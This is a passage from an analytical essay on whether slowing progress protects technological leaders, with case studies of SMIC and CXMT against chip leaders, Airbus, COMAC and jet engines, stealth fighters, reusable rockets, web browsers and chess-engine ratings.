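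This is how followers give up in the race models of Harris and Vickers, and it supports the view that difficulty protects leaders. But most of the firms dropped out while progress was fast. Of the 24 companies that disappeared from the list, 17 did so between 1999 and 2007, when generations arrived every two years, faster than in the 1990s. Rising costs drove them out, and would have done so whether or not the extra spending kept up the pace.

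Intel lost its lead even though most of its competitors dropped out. In 2007 it was ahead of nine other companies, and one of the two that stayed in the race later overtook it. When the weakest competitors drop out, the leader gains little protection, because they were the least likely to catch up anyway.

### SMIC and the machines it cannot buy

SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, kept trying to catch up, with state support but limited access to equipment.

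| TSMC's generation | TSMC | SMIC's equivalent | SMIC's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometres | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |
| 6 nanometres | 2020 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | Not by June 2026 | At least 6 years |

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's phones on its newest process, N+3. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured the chip's narrowest wiring at 32.5 nanometres from one line to the next, tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's far more advanced 18A chips. They call this comparison true but cherry-picked. According to Tom's Hardware's account of their work, N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's 6-nanometre process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre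 processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's newest phone chip is therefore made on a less advanced process than its 2020 chip, which TSMC made at 5 nanometres before American sanctions ended the arrangement.

The lag looks shorter in the finished product, since good chip design can make up for part of a manufacturing lag. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in leading Android phones of three years earlier, although its manufacturing process is five years behind.

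The main obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a short enough wavelength to print fine lines in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several passes to print the finest patterns. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error.

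The passes must also line up with one another. Since 2023, as heise reports in *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, ASML has been unable to sell China its most precise DUV machines either. ASML's latest model aligns a wafer to within less than one nanometre, while the one approved for China aligns it to within 1.6. Poor alignment causes more trouble when a pattern takes four passes than when it takes one, so this restriction does most harm to the method SMIC uses to get round the ban on EUV.

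It is hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused. SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC at 14 nanometres, a generation that does not need EUV. Its lag has since grown by at least two years and will keep growing until it produces a 5-nanometre chip. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because each generation is harder than the last. GlobalFoundries and UMC were free to buy EUV machines but stopped at 12 or 14 nanometres. SMIC went further than either without EUV, with billions from the Chinese government and a large customer, Huawei, that had no other supplier.

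The controls seem to have slowed SMIC without stopping it. In terms of Gan's rule, they reduced diffusion, because new machines contain a lot of other people's research, and they made SMIC's own research less productive. In 2020, *Why AI Chips Matter*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that coordinated restrictions could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. That forecast is still reasonable six years later. TSMC has also slowed, to about three years a generation, but this has not helped SMIC catch up.

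### Memory chips: a follower that closed in

Chinese makers of memory chips have done much better. *DRAM* is the working memory of computers and phones, and its leading makers have long been Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny container, and it became hard to shrink because smaller containers hold less charge. Samsung shrank the features in its chips by about 70% between 2007 and 2016, from about 60 nanometres to 18. Over the next nine years, the leaders shrank theirs by only about a third, to about 12.

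CXMT, founded in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, began selling DRAM in 2019. Its delay in reaching each new product standard has either shortened or stayed the same. The dates are approximate.

| Type of DRAM | First of the leaders | CXMT | CXMT's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, for computers | 2013 | 2019 | 6 years |
| LPDDR5, for phones | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years |
| DDR5, for computers | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
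| LPDDR5X, for phones | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |
| LPDDR6, for phones | 2026 | 2026 | Less than a year |

The last row relies on *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, which reports that a flagship phone with CXMT's chips was one of the earliest to use LPDDR6. Meeting a product standard is also easier than matching a manufacturing process, because a firm can meet the standard with older, more expensive methods.

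In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation process, with key features 11.95 nanometres apart. The company claims that this process matches the most advanced ones its rivals use, according to The News International's *China's CXMT closes DRAM gap with rivals* (2026). If so, CXMT is about a year behind, since the leaders reached that generation around 2025. If its process is closer to the previous generation, the lag is about three years. CXMT's first chips, at 19 nanometres, were also about three years behind Samsung's, so whether the gap has narrowed depends on the claim. By CXMT's account, it took seven years to make the progress that took the leaders nine.

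Cost is the main reason for doubt. CXMT plans to use a new cell design that could shrink each memory cell by a third, but Jie (2026) reports in *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?* that extra processing steps and low yields (the share of chips that work) could cancel the saving. Samsung showed a working prototype of the same kind of design in February 2026. CXMT also trails in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips need. A research director at Gavekal Technologies calls the remaining gap "hard to close" in Chen (2026), *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*.

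CXMT looks stronger when measured by sales. Chen reports that it took 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, which makes it the fourth-largest producer. Its quarterly revenue rose more than sevenfold. But most producers had an extraordinary year because AI had created a memory shortage, and SK hynix's operating profit also rose more than sevenfold. CXMT aims for 30% of the market by 2030, though Shilov's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (2026) describes access to advanced tools as the bottleneck.

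CXMT's gains may be due to state money as well as slow progress at the frontier. Chen notes that government funding helped CXMT enter the industry, and the company lost money for years before the 2026 boom. A private company with the same losses might well have left, as many processor makers did.

CXMT also acquired knowledge from outside. It began with patents and technical files from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and it recruited experienced engineers abroad. In 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged former Samsung employees with leaking DRAM manufacturing secrets to the company. Such knowledge would explain how CXMT could make 19-nanometre chips within three years of its founding.

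Comparing CXMT with two other companies helps to separate the effects of subsidies, hiring and slow progress in DRAM. SMIC also had subsidies and experienced recruits, including Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who had then worked for Samsung, but it fell further behind, so subsidies and hiring were not enough. Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker two decades older than CXMT, faced the same slow progress and had freer access to equipment, but it is now smaller and less advanced than CXMT, so slow progress was not enough either.

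CXMT probably needed both the DRAM slowdown and outside help. DRAM had shrunk so little that older machines could still reach the frontier. Micron used no EUV until its 2025 generation, and CXMT reached 11.95 nanometres by printing in four passes with DUV. Subsidy and borrowed knowledge then let CXMT advance faster than the leaders had. Three companies are too few to estimate how much each cause contributed.

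Followers have a further advantage in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In the 2010s its makers stopped shrinking the cells and began stacking them in layers, so experience with the old method lost some of its value, much as in the model of Brezis and colleagues. China's YMTC, also founded in 2016, developed a way to build the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bond them together. By the second quarter of 2026 it was third in the world, with 16.5% of shipments. Korean media have reported that Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents, which would mean that knowledge has begun to flow from the follower to the leader.

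### The lags compared

| Leader and follower | Lag before | Lag after | Who slowed | Follower rule that fits | Intuition supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and TSMC | 3 years (2011) | TSMC ahead by 1 year (2019) and over 3 (2023) | Intel alone | Own research | A leader that slows loses its lead |
| TSMC and GlobalFoundries | About 1 year at 14 nanometres | 8 years since TSMC's 7 nanometres, with no equivalent | GlobalFoundries, which stopped | Gives up | Difficulty protects leaders |
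| TSMC and SMIC | About 4 years (2019) | At least 6 years (2026) | Both, with export controls on SMIC | Own research and restricted diffusion | Difficulty protects leaders, with help from governments |
| DRAM leaders and CXMT | About 3 years by process (2019) | 1 to 3 years by process (2026) | The leaders, as shrinking became harder | Own research and diffusion, with subsidy | Slow progress helps followers |

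The DRAM case is the best support for the intuition that slow progress lets followers catch up, but it relies on CXMT's own claim about its process, and the company had years of public money. The evidence for the opposite intuition is stronger, because two dozen companies left the leading edge and none has returned. The cost of the next step protected the leaders there. That cost is less of a barrier to a follower whose government will pay it, and the United States and its allies have relied on export controls to hold back such a rival in chips.

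## Leads in aircraft, engines and rockets

Airliners have been improving slowly for much longer than memory chips have, and their speed has barely increased since the 1950s. Their history therefore shows what happens to a lead when progress stays slow for decades.

### A ceiling on speed and slow gains in fuel

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 80% of the speed of sound. Today an Airbus A320neo cruises at about 78% and a Boeing 787 at 85%. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025) points out that an aircraft designed to fly faster generally burns more fuel for each tonne it carries. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but its makers built only 20. Boeing later designed an airliner to cruise just below the speed of sound, then cancelled it and used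 the technology in the 787.

Airliner cruising speed has reached a practical ceiling, because faster airliners are possible but airlines won't pay for them. As a result, no manufacturer leads on speed any more. China's C919, the first large airliner from a new manufacturer, cruises about as fast as the A320neo.

Early jets were faster than piston-engined airliners but less fuel-efficient. Transport & Environment's *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* concludes that the last piston-engined airliners were as fuel-efficient as the average jet decades later.

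The fuel burn of new jets has not yet reached a limit, but it falls slowly. Hameed and Rutherford, writing for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimate that new jets in 2024 burned 43% less fuel to carry a tonne one kilometre than new jets in 1970, a fall of about 1% a year. Fuel burn fell 3.4% a year in the early 1980s, almost not at all from 1995 to 2004, and 3.5% a year in the late 2010s, and it has not fallen since 2020. Most of the reduction comes from new designs, each of which burns about 15% less fuel than the aircraft it replaces.

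When progress averages 1% a year, a 15% saving equals about 16 years of progress, so a small performance gap in this industry can mean a long lag.

The industry is also bringing out fewer designs. Manufacturers introduced 32 new types in the late 1990s and four between 2020 and 2024. According to the ICCT, the only new type they have committed to before 2035 is Boeing's 777X. A follower will therefore be trying to match nearly the same aircraft for about a decade.

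### Airbus draws level with Boeing

Airbus, a European consortium, delivered its first aircraft in 1974, when Boeing was the leader.

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries | Airbus's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4 | 189 | 2% |
| 1984 | 48 | 146 | 25% |
| 1994 | 123 | 272 | 31% |
| 2003 | 305 | 281 | 52% |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 | 50% |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 | 69% |
| 2025 | 793 | 600 | 57% |
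| 2026, to October | 621 | 524 | 54% |

The Boeing figures leave out McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997, so they overstate Airbus's early share of the whole market.

Airbus took 29 years to overtake Boeing in deliveries, but it caught up in technology much sooner. In 1988 its A320 became the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, followed in 1995. Boeing's sales lead lasted about 15 years longer than its technical lead, probably because an airline that changes supplier has to retrain its crews and mechanics.

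When Airbus started, its member companies had already built jets, including Concorde. It bought engines from the same companies as Boeing, and European governments lent it money on easy terms. The World Trade Organization later ruled that both Airbus and Boeing had received illegal subsidies.

Boeing had also slowed down. Hameed and Rutherford blame the poor fuel savings of 1990 to 2005 on older types that stayed in production, and an analyst quoted in DW's *Airbus Overtakes Boeing* (2004) gave the age of Boeing's products as the main reason it lost first place. But Boeing told FlightGlobal that it had cut production to match falling demand while Airbus chased market share. Boeing's deliveries did fall by a quarter in 2003, while Airbus made two more aircraft than the year before. The cut explains why Airbus overtook Boeing that year, but not Airbus's gains over the previous three decades.

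Since then Boeing and Airbus have taken turns in the lead. Boeing delivered more aircraft than Airbus every year from 2012 to 2018. Regulators grounded its 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 157 in 2020. They recovered to 600 in 2025, the highest total since 2018 (The National, 2026). Despite the fall in deliveries, Boeing had more unfilled orders at the end of 2025 than before the grounding. Airbus's production was booked for years ahead, so many customers had no alternative.

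### China's C919 and its Western engines

COMAC, China's state-owned airliner maker, began work on the C919 in 2008 to compete with the A320 and the 737. It planned a first flight in 2014 and production of 150 aircraft a year by 2020. The C919 first flew in 2017 and carried its first commercial passengers on 28 May 2023. COMAC had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Airbus delivers more A320-family jets than that in an average month. But Airbus delivered only 40 aircraft in its first four years, so a slow start doesn't show that COMAC will fail.

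The C919 looks competitive on fuel efficiency. Hameed and Rutherford modelled its emissions and estimate that it is 12% below an international limit that will apply to all new airliners from 2028, compared with 9% to 11% for a group of recent Western aircraft that includes the A320neo. The limit depends on an aircraft's weight, so these margins don't directly compare fuel use per passenger. Still, if the C919 roughly matches the A320neo, which entered service in 2016, COMAC was about seven years behind when the C919 began flying passengers.

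Much of that efficiency comes from the engines, which COMAC buys from the same supplier as the leaders. The C919 uses a version of the LEAP engine, which also powers the 737 MAX and many A320neos. Its maker, CFM International, is a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran.

This dependence may limit COMAC's production. COMAC's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026, according to CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, as trade tensions restricted its access to Western engines and flight electronics. CAPA notes that COMAC's programmes are still maturing, so trade may not explain the whole fall.

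The LEAP first ran in September 2013 and was carrying passengers in 2016. Its intended Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, first ran in May 2018 and is still in development more than eight years later. COMAC is therefore about seven years behind on the whole aircraft but at least ten behind on an engine of its own.

### Why engine makers stay ahead

Jet engines improve gradually. CFM's LEAP, for example, burns about 15% less fuel than the engine it replaced. China still has not caught up, which suggests that slow progress alone is not enough for followers to do so.

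A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and uses the hot gas to turn a turbine, which drives the compressor and the large fan at the front. Hotter gas makes the engine more efficient, so designers run the turbine in gas hotter than the melting point of its metal blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal, with narrow passages inside for cooling air, and coat it with a heat-resistant ceramic.

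A rival can buy an engine, cut open a blade and analyse the alloy, but this doesn't show how fast the metal cooled in the mould or which small flaws cause a crack after thousands of hours. Engineers learn these things from years of failed castings and long tests, and much of what they learn is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have but can't fully write down. The former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line quoted by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, in the defence publication War on the Rocks.

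Reliability is another barrier. The Gillis argue in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Civil regulators also require proof that an engine can survive a broken fan blade or a flock of birds. Established makers have records from thousands of engines in daily use, which a newcomer can't get until airlines trust its engines.

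Espionage has evidently not overcome these barriers. American prosecutors and the security firm CrowdStrike say that hackers linked to Chinese intelligence broke into several of the C919's foreign suppliers between 2010 and 2015, including GE's aviation business and Safran. In 2022 an American court sentenced a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aerospace secrets. The stolen files may well have saved Chinese engineers some work, but did not give them an airliner engine ready for service.

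China has done better with military engines, although the dates are less certain. Its WS-10 fighter engine began regular service around 2010, about 35 years after the comparable American F100. The more powerful WS-15 is intended for the J-20 stealth fighter, which appears to have flown with two of them in 2023, 18 years after the engine's American counterpart entered service in the F-22. The lag is shrinking but still long. Military buyers can accept shorter engine lives and more maintenance than airlines can, which may explain why China's civil engines came later.

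Engines are therefore a technology with very little diffusion, so a field-wide slowdown should lengthen the follower's lag.

### Stealth fighters and the argument from complexity

America's F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's first operational stealth aircraft, the J-20, in 2017, a lag of about 11 years. The gap is longer if measured from America's first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, which first flew in 1981, 30 years before the J-20. But the F-117 was a small bomber and the J-20 is an air-combat fighter, so the F-22 is a better comparison.

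In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) use this rivalry to argue that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. Their argument challenges the *advantage of backwardness*, a common assumption in the study of international relations that a rising country can catch up cheaply by copying what others have paid to invent.

The Gillis argue that a modern weapon contains far more parts and software than an old one, and all of them must work together. Making one therefore takes specialised suppliers, test facilities and engineers with long experience of similar systems. A country without that base can't use stolen designs well, and building the base costs much of what copying was supposed to save. The internet and global trade have made technology easier to spread, but on this view the difficulty of absorbing it has grown faster.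 The Gillis drew the same conclusion about industrial espionage in an interview with Gady (2019).

The Gillis support their argument with two cases. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906. Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service less than three years later, in October 1909. China has taken much longer to build a rival to American stealth fighters, despite modern communications and extensive espionage, and in their judgment it had not succeeded by 2019.

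The comparison has a serious weakness, because the cases differ in more than complexity. Imperial Germany already had some of the world's best steelworks and shipyards in 1906, while China in the 1990s was a poor country with a weak aircraft industry. China would have lagged further behind than Germany did even if fighters had been no more complex than battleships.

Comparing China with itself at different times avoids this problem, but makes it hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of China's industrial growth. America's F-16 entered service around 1979 and China's roughly comparable J-10 around 2005, a lag of about 26 years. The lag between the F-22 and the J-20 was only 11 years, although the J-20 is much more complex than the J-10. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that growing complexity protects the leader, unless China's industry improved even faster than fighters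 became complex. That is possible, since China's economy grew enormously in those years, and complexity may have kept the lag from shrinking further.

The dates also understate China's lag. The first J-20s flew with Russian engines so, like the C919, they entered service with a foreign version of the hardest part to build. Outsiders can't measure how well either fighter would perform in combat, and an aircraft that looks similar may still be years behind in its sensors, software or stealth coatings.

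Others were less confident than the Gillis that American superiority would last. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019, *Correspondence*). CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American military technology, although the Soviet Union never had. An essay on China-US Focus defends the older view that imitation lets China build new weapons faster and more cheaply, but concedes that a country can waste the opportunity that being behind gives it.

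USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to an American congressional commission in 2014, suggests that the two views can be combined. It attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing together with foreign parts and technology, some of it stolen. It describes Chinese research as too weak to build modern weapons, except in a few areas such as missiles. So imitation worked, but only once China had factories that could use what it acquired. Strength in missiles also matters, because a country that can't match a rival's fighters may be able to threaten their airfields with missiles.

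Complexity slows the leader as well as the follower, and it can't preserve the lead of a country that stops building. The F-22 entered service 15 years after its prototype flew in 1990. America stopped building F-22s after fewer than 200 and moved to the smaller F-35. China kept building J-20s and, by outside estimates, now has more of them than America has F-22s.

### Rockets: a leader that kept moving

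In December 2015, SpaceX landed the booster of a Falcon 9 on a flight that put satellites into orbit. The booster is the rocket's large first stage, and throwing it away after each flight is a major cost of spaceflight. No one else landed the booster of an orbital rocket for almost ten years.

| Organisation | Rocket | First booster landed or caught after an orbital launch | Lag behind SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
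| SpaceX | Falcon 9 | December 2015 | |
| Blue Origin (United States) | New Glenn | November 2025 | Almost 10 years |
| China's state space industry | Long March-10B | July 2026 | 10½ years |
| LandSpace (China, private) | Zhuque-3 | August 2026 | 10 years and 8 months |

China's first successful booster recovery used a different method from SpaceX's. The Long March-10B booster dropped into a net on a platform at sea (Zhang, 2026, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch*). LandSpace's booster landed upright on the ground 390 km from the launch site (*China becomes first to recover orbital rockets using two methods*, 2026).

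SpaceX's videos showed everyone that a booster could land, but American law treats rockets much like weapons, so foreign companies could not buy the parts or easily hire the engineers. Still, knowing that it was possible must have helped. China's Long March-10B had its booster recovered on its first flight, whereas SpaceX first landed a booster on the Falcon 9's twentieth. The Chinese record as a whole is less impressive, since Scripps News' *China advances reusable rocket program with successful booster recovery* (2026) mentions several failed attempts in the preceding months.

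The ten-year lag overstates how hard the step was for a determined rival. LandSpace presented its Zhuque-3 design in 2023 and landed one within three years. For much of the lag, rivals had not seriously begun, because many in the industry doubted that reuse would pay. Once they did, they caught up in far less time than the calendar lag, which is the reverse of Gan's estimate for Chinese AI.

SpaceX, meanwhile, kept improving. It first flew a used booster in March 2017, launched more than 160 Falcon rockets in 2025, and has flown individual boosters more than 30 times each. According to *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (Wall, 2026), China planned to reuse its recovered booster by the end of 2026. If it does, it will be almost ten years behind SpaceX on that milestone as well, so it will not have caught up, however quickly it learned to land.

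More competitors are close behind. *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026) lists five other Chinese rockets that could soon become reusable. In chipmaking, by contrast, rising costs drove out most competitors. A new rocket is expensive, but far cheaper than an advanced chip factory, and once a few companies have shown that reuse works, investors and governments will pay for others to try.

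### When a plateau ends a lead

| Case | Lag by date | Who slowed | How knowledge travelled | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | None | Everyone | Openly visible | Yes, set by cost |
| Boeing and Airbus | Technology level by 1988, deliveries by 2003 | Everyone, and Boeing more | Own experience and shared engine suppliers | Only on speed |
| Airbus and COMAC | About 7 years on the whole aircraft | Airbus and Boeing, with few new designs | Bought engines and electronics, some theft | Only on speed |
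| Airliner engines | At least 10 years | Everyone, gradually | Very little | Not yet |
| American and Chinese stealth fighters | About 11 years | America, which ended F-22 production | Foreign parts and espionage | None clear |
| SpaceX and China | 10½ years to the first recovery | Nobody | Public demonstration | Not yet |

A "plateau" can mean that a measure has stopped rising or that it is rising slowly, and the two have opposite effects on a lead. Aircraft speed stopped rising, so every serious manufacturer reached the same level. Engines kept improving in small steps, and each step used experience that established makers had and newcomers lacked. The established makers have kept their lead for decades, even though, on the simple view, such slow progress should have let followers catch up.

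A slow field also helps followers when they can buy the part that is hardest to make. Airbus and COMAC both entered with engines from established makers, which let them compete on the rest of the aircraft. Airbus could count on its supply, but COMAC's depends on relations between Washington and Beijing. Buying the part shortens a follower's lag on the finished product but may lengthen its lag on the part itself, because it has less reason to develop its own.

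Complexity preserves a lead when the follower must relearn what the leader knows and the leader keeps working. The fighter and engine cases support this, but less strongly than the Gillis argue, because China's lag has shortened in both as its industry has grown.

Their argument applies better to training AI models than to keeping trained models from being copied. Training a leading model probably takes much unwritten skill, as casting a turbine blade does. But while someone who steals an engine still can't make another, someone who steals a trained model can copy the file and run it on any suitable computers without knowing how its developer made it.

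## Leads in software

Technical leads in software have mostly been short, but customers have often stayed with the old leader for years after rivals caught up. We would expect short leads because a program is as easy to copy as a trained AI model. Rivals that can't get the file can still use the product, see what it does and write something similar, and programmers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

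### Internet Explorer stands still

Microsoft came late to the web. It formed its browser team in October 1994, just as Netscape, the early leader, posted the first test version of its Navigator. The team's founder, Slivka (2021), recalls in *6/15/2022* that Microsoft licensed the code of an older browser, Mosaic, in December and drew up an eight-week development plan in January. Internet Explorer went on sale in August 1995, and by 2002 about 95% of web users had it.

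Microsoft then nearly stopped developing Internet Explorer. Version 6 came out in August 2001 and version 7 in October 2006, more than five years later. In Creative Bloq's interview *Dean Hachamovitch*, the head of the Internet Explorer team defended the gap by pointing to smaller releases in between, above all a security overhaul for Windows XP in 2004. Coding Horror's *Because IE6 is the new Netscape 4.7x*, however, complains that Microsoft "inexplicably" stopped work for more than three years on a product that millions of people used every day.

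*How Microsoft Lost the API War*, a 2004 essay quoted in michelf.ca's *Why did Internet Explorer ceased evolving*, gives one explanation for why Microsoft stopped improving its browser. Better browsers would have let people run applications over the web on any computer, and Microsoft earned its money from applications that needed Windows. This is Reinganum's argument about leaders who would be replacing their own product. The explanation is an outsider's inference, but it fits the timing better than the idea that Microsoft had run out of things to improve, since other browsers kept improving.

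Firefox 1.0, released on 9 November 2004, let people open several pages as tabs in one window, which Internet Explorer did not offer until version 7. Its developers built on browser source code that Netscape had published in 1998, when it was losing to Microsoft. If Firefox marks the end of Microsoft's technical lead, rivals took a little over three years to catch up with a leader that had almost stopped improving its browser. Some would date the end of the lead earlier, since less popular browsers already had tabs.

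The market moved much more slowly. According to Datamation's *What do James Bond, the Roman Empire and Netscape have in common?*, people downloaded Firefox more than 25 million times in its first 100 days, but by mid-February 2005 it had only about 6% of American users. Google's Chrome followed in 2008. The worldwide figures below come from the analytics firm StatCounter.

| January | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
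|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65% | 27% | 1% |
| 2010 | 55% | 32% | 6% |
| 2011 | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| 2012 | 37% | 25% | 28% |
| 2013 | 31% | 21% | 37% |

Internet Explorer kept more than half of all users until September 2010, and Chrome did not pass it until May 2012. Its market lead outlasted its technical lead by about seven and a half years. Windows came with the browser installed, and many companies had built internal websites that worked properly only in version 6.

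Resuming work on Internet Explorer did not restore Microsoft's lead. Creative Bloq thought version 7 was good, but that Firefox seemed to have inspired much of it. In 2020 Microsoft rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on the open code behind Chrome. Edge now has about 5% of users and Chrome about 69%, though the two share most of their technology. A follower that can take the leader's code for free has hardly any technical lag, but in browsers that has not been enough to win users back.

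### Forty years of chess engines

Chess programs, or *engines*, provide the best record of software leads, because testers can play them against each other and rate them on one scale. An engine rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 64%. From 1984 to 2023 a Swedish association, the SSDF, tested engines on standard computers and published a rating list. The yearly gain in the table is measured from the previous leader's last year-end rating.

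| First at the end of | Leader | Top rating at the end of the period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1991 | Mephisto chess computers | 2127 | 71 |
| 1992–2002 | Seven programs, none for two year-ends running | 2759 | 57 |
| 2003–2005 | Shredder | 2808 | 16 |
| 2006–2012 | Rybka | 3221 | 59 |
| 2013–2014 | Komodo | 3295 | 37 |
| 2015 | Stockfish | 3334 | 39 |
| 2016–2017 | Komodo | 3406 | 36 |
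| 2018–2021 | Stockfish | 3578 | 43 |
| 2022–2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 | 4 |

Rybka's average combines a 303-point jump in 2008, when the list moved to a much faster computer, with four years of no gain after that.

Leaders kept first place longer when the top rating rose more slowly. Between 1995 and 2023 it rose by 30 points or more in 16 of the 28 years, and first place changed hands in 11 of those. In the 12 slower years first place changed hands in only 3. This is weaker support than it appears for the view that slow progress protects leaders, because a challenger takes first place by beating the old record, which itself raises the top rating. A fairer test would separate the leader's own progress from the challengers', but the yearly list doesn't allow that.

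The list also overstates how long Rybka led. In the forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?*, Dan Cooper recalculated ratings year by year from the games of another testing group, CCRL. The margin is the leader's advantage over the best engine from a different developer.

| Year | Leader | Nearest rival | Margin | Draws between equal engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka | Zappa | 61 points | 47% |
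| 2008 | Rybka | Naum | 90 points | 48% |
| 2009 | Rybka | Naum | 96 points | 48% |
| 2010 | Houdini | Rybka | 50 points | 55% |
| 2011 | Houdini | Rybka | 64 points | 52% |
| 2012 | Houdini | Critter | 82 points | 58% |

The chess engine Rybka 3, released in August 2008, led its rivals by almost 100 rating points in 2009. In 2010, versions of Houdini and Stockfish were at least as strong, so rivals took about two years to catch up with a clear leader. Houdini's 2010 rating is based on only 50 games. In 2013, Houdini and Stockfish tied for first.

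*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that engines gained 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Engines used about 38% more computing power each year, which on its own corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points. Faster processors became available to every developer at the same time, so they did little to widen the gaps between developers.

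### Why the gaps shrink near the top

The better two engines are, the more often they draw, and draws squeeze the ratings together. If *d* is the share of games drawn and *w* is the stronger engine's share of the decided games, then

score = d/2 + (1 − d) × w

and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)). Suppose the stronger engine always wins four decided games out of five.

| Games drawn | Stronger engine's score | Rating gap |
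|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 108 points |
| 90% | 53% | 21 points |
| 99% | 50.3% | 2 points |

The stronger engine is just as dominant in the last row as in the first, whenever there is a winner at all.

Draws can make one chess engine's lead over another look much smaller. In a forum experiment, *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, a newer Stockfish played 3,000 games against Stockfish 8 from balanced endgames, won 74, lost 51 and drew the rest. That is a lead of 2.7 Elo points, or about 65 if only the decided games count. Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster who worked on Komodo, explains this way of counting in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* and points out that it avoids the usual shrinking of gains at longer time limits.

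Most testers now reduce draws another way, by starting games from openings that already favour one side and having each engine play both colours. Kaufman (2021), in *Dragon 2.6 elo so far*, says this magnifies rating differences, whereas the best engines on powerful computers draw almost every game from ordinary openings. However, a contributor to *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* gave one copy of Stockfish twice as much searching as another and found that this made no difference in about a quarter of the positions, because they were too lopsided.

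Whether progress in chess engines appears to have slowed depends on the rating scale. The SSDF's top rating rose by only 13 points from 2020 to 2023. But Stockfish's developers put version 16, released in 2023, up to 50 points above its predecessor, and they report gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 for the three major versions since. The total is up to 186 points in under four and a half years, or roughly 42 a year, about the same as in the late 2010s. These are the developers' best figures from matches between successive versions, which tend to exaggerate gains. Still, the scale probably accounts for most of the apparent plateau. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* supports a similar view. When one engine had more time, engines rated around 3550 could still lose badly, so there was room to improve.

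Extra strength in chess engines hardly ever changes the result of an ordinary game, so the engines have reached a ceiling for anyone who only wants that result.

The leading chess engines now have very similar ratings. On CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, Torch held first place in November 2025, Stockfish in February 2026 and Reckless in September 2026. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows Reckless 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18, about the size of the margin of error, and the top ten within 58 points. Despite these small gaps, Stockfish has won the last twelve main seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament, in a run that began in 2020. That run is nearly as long as Mephisto's and Rybka's leads on the SSDF list. TCEC's finals use openings chosen to produce decisive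 games, which may be why a small advantage shows up there so reliably.

### A leader with no secrets

Anyone can read, copy and change Stockfish's code. By the reasoning about diffusion, its lead should have vanished.

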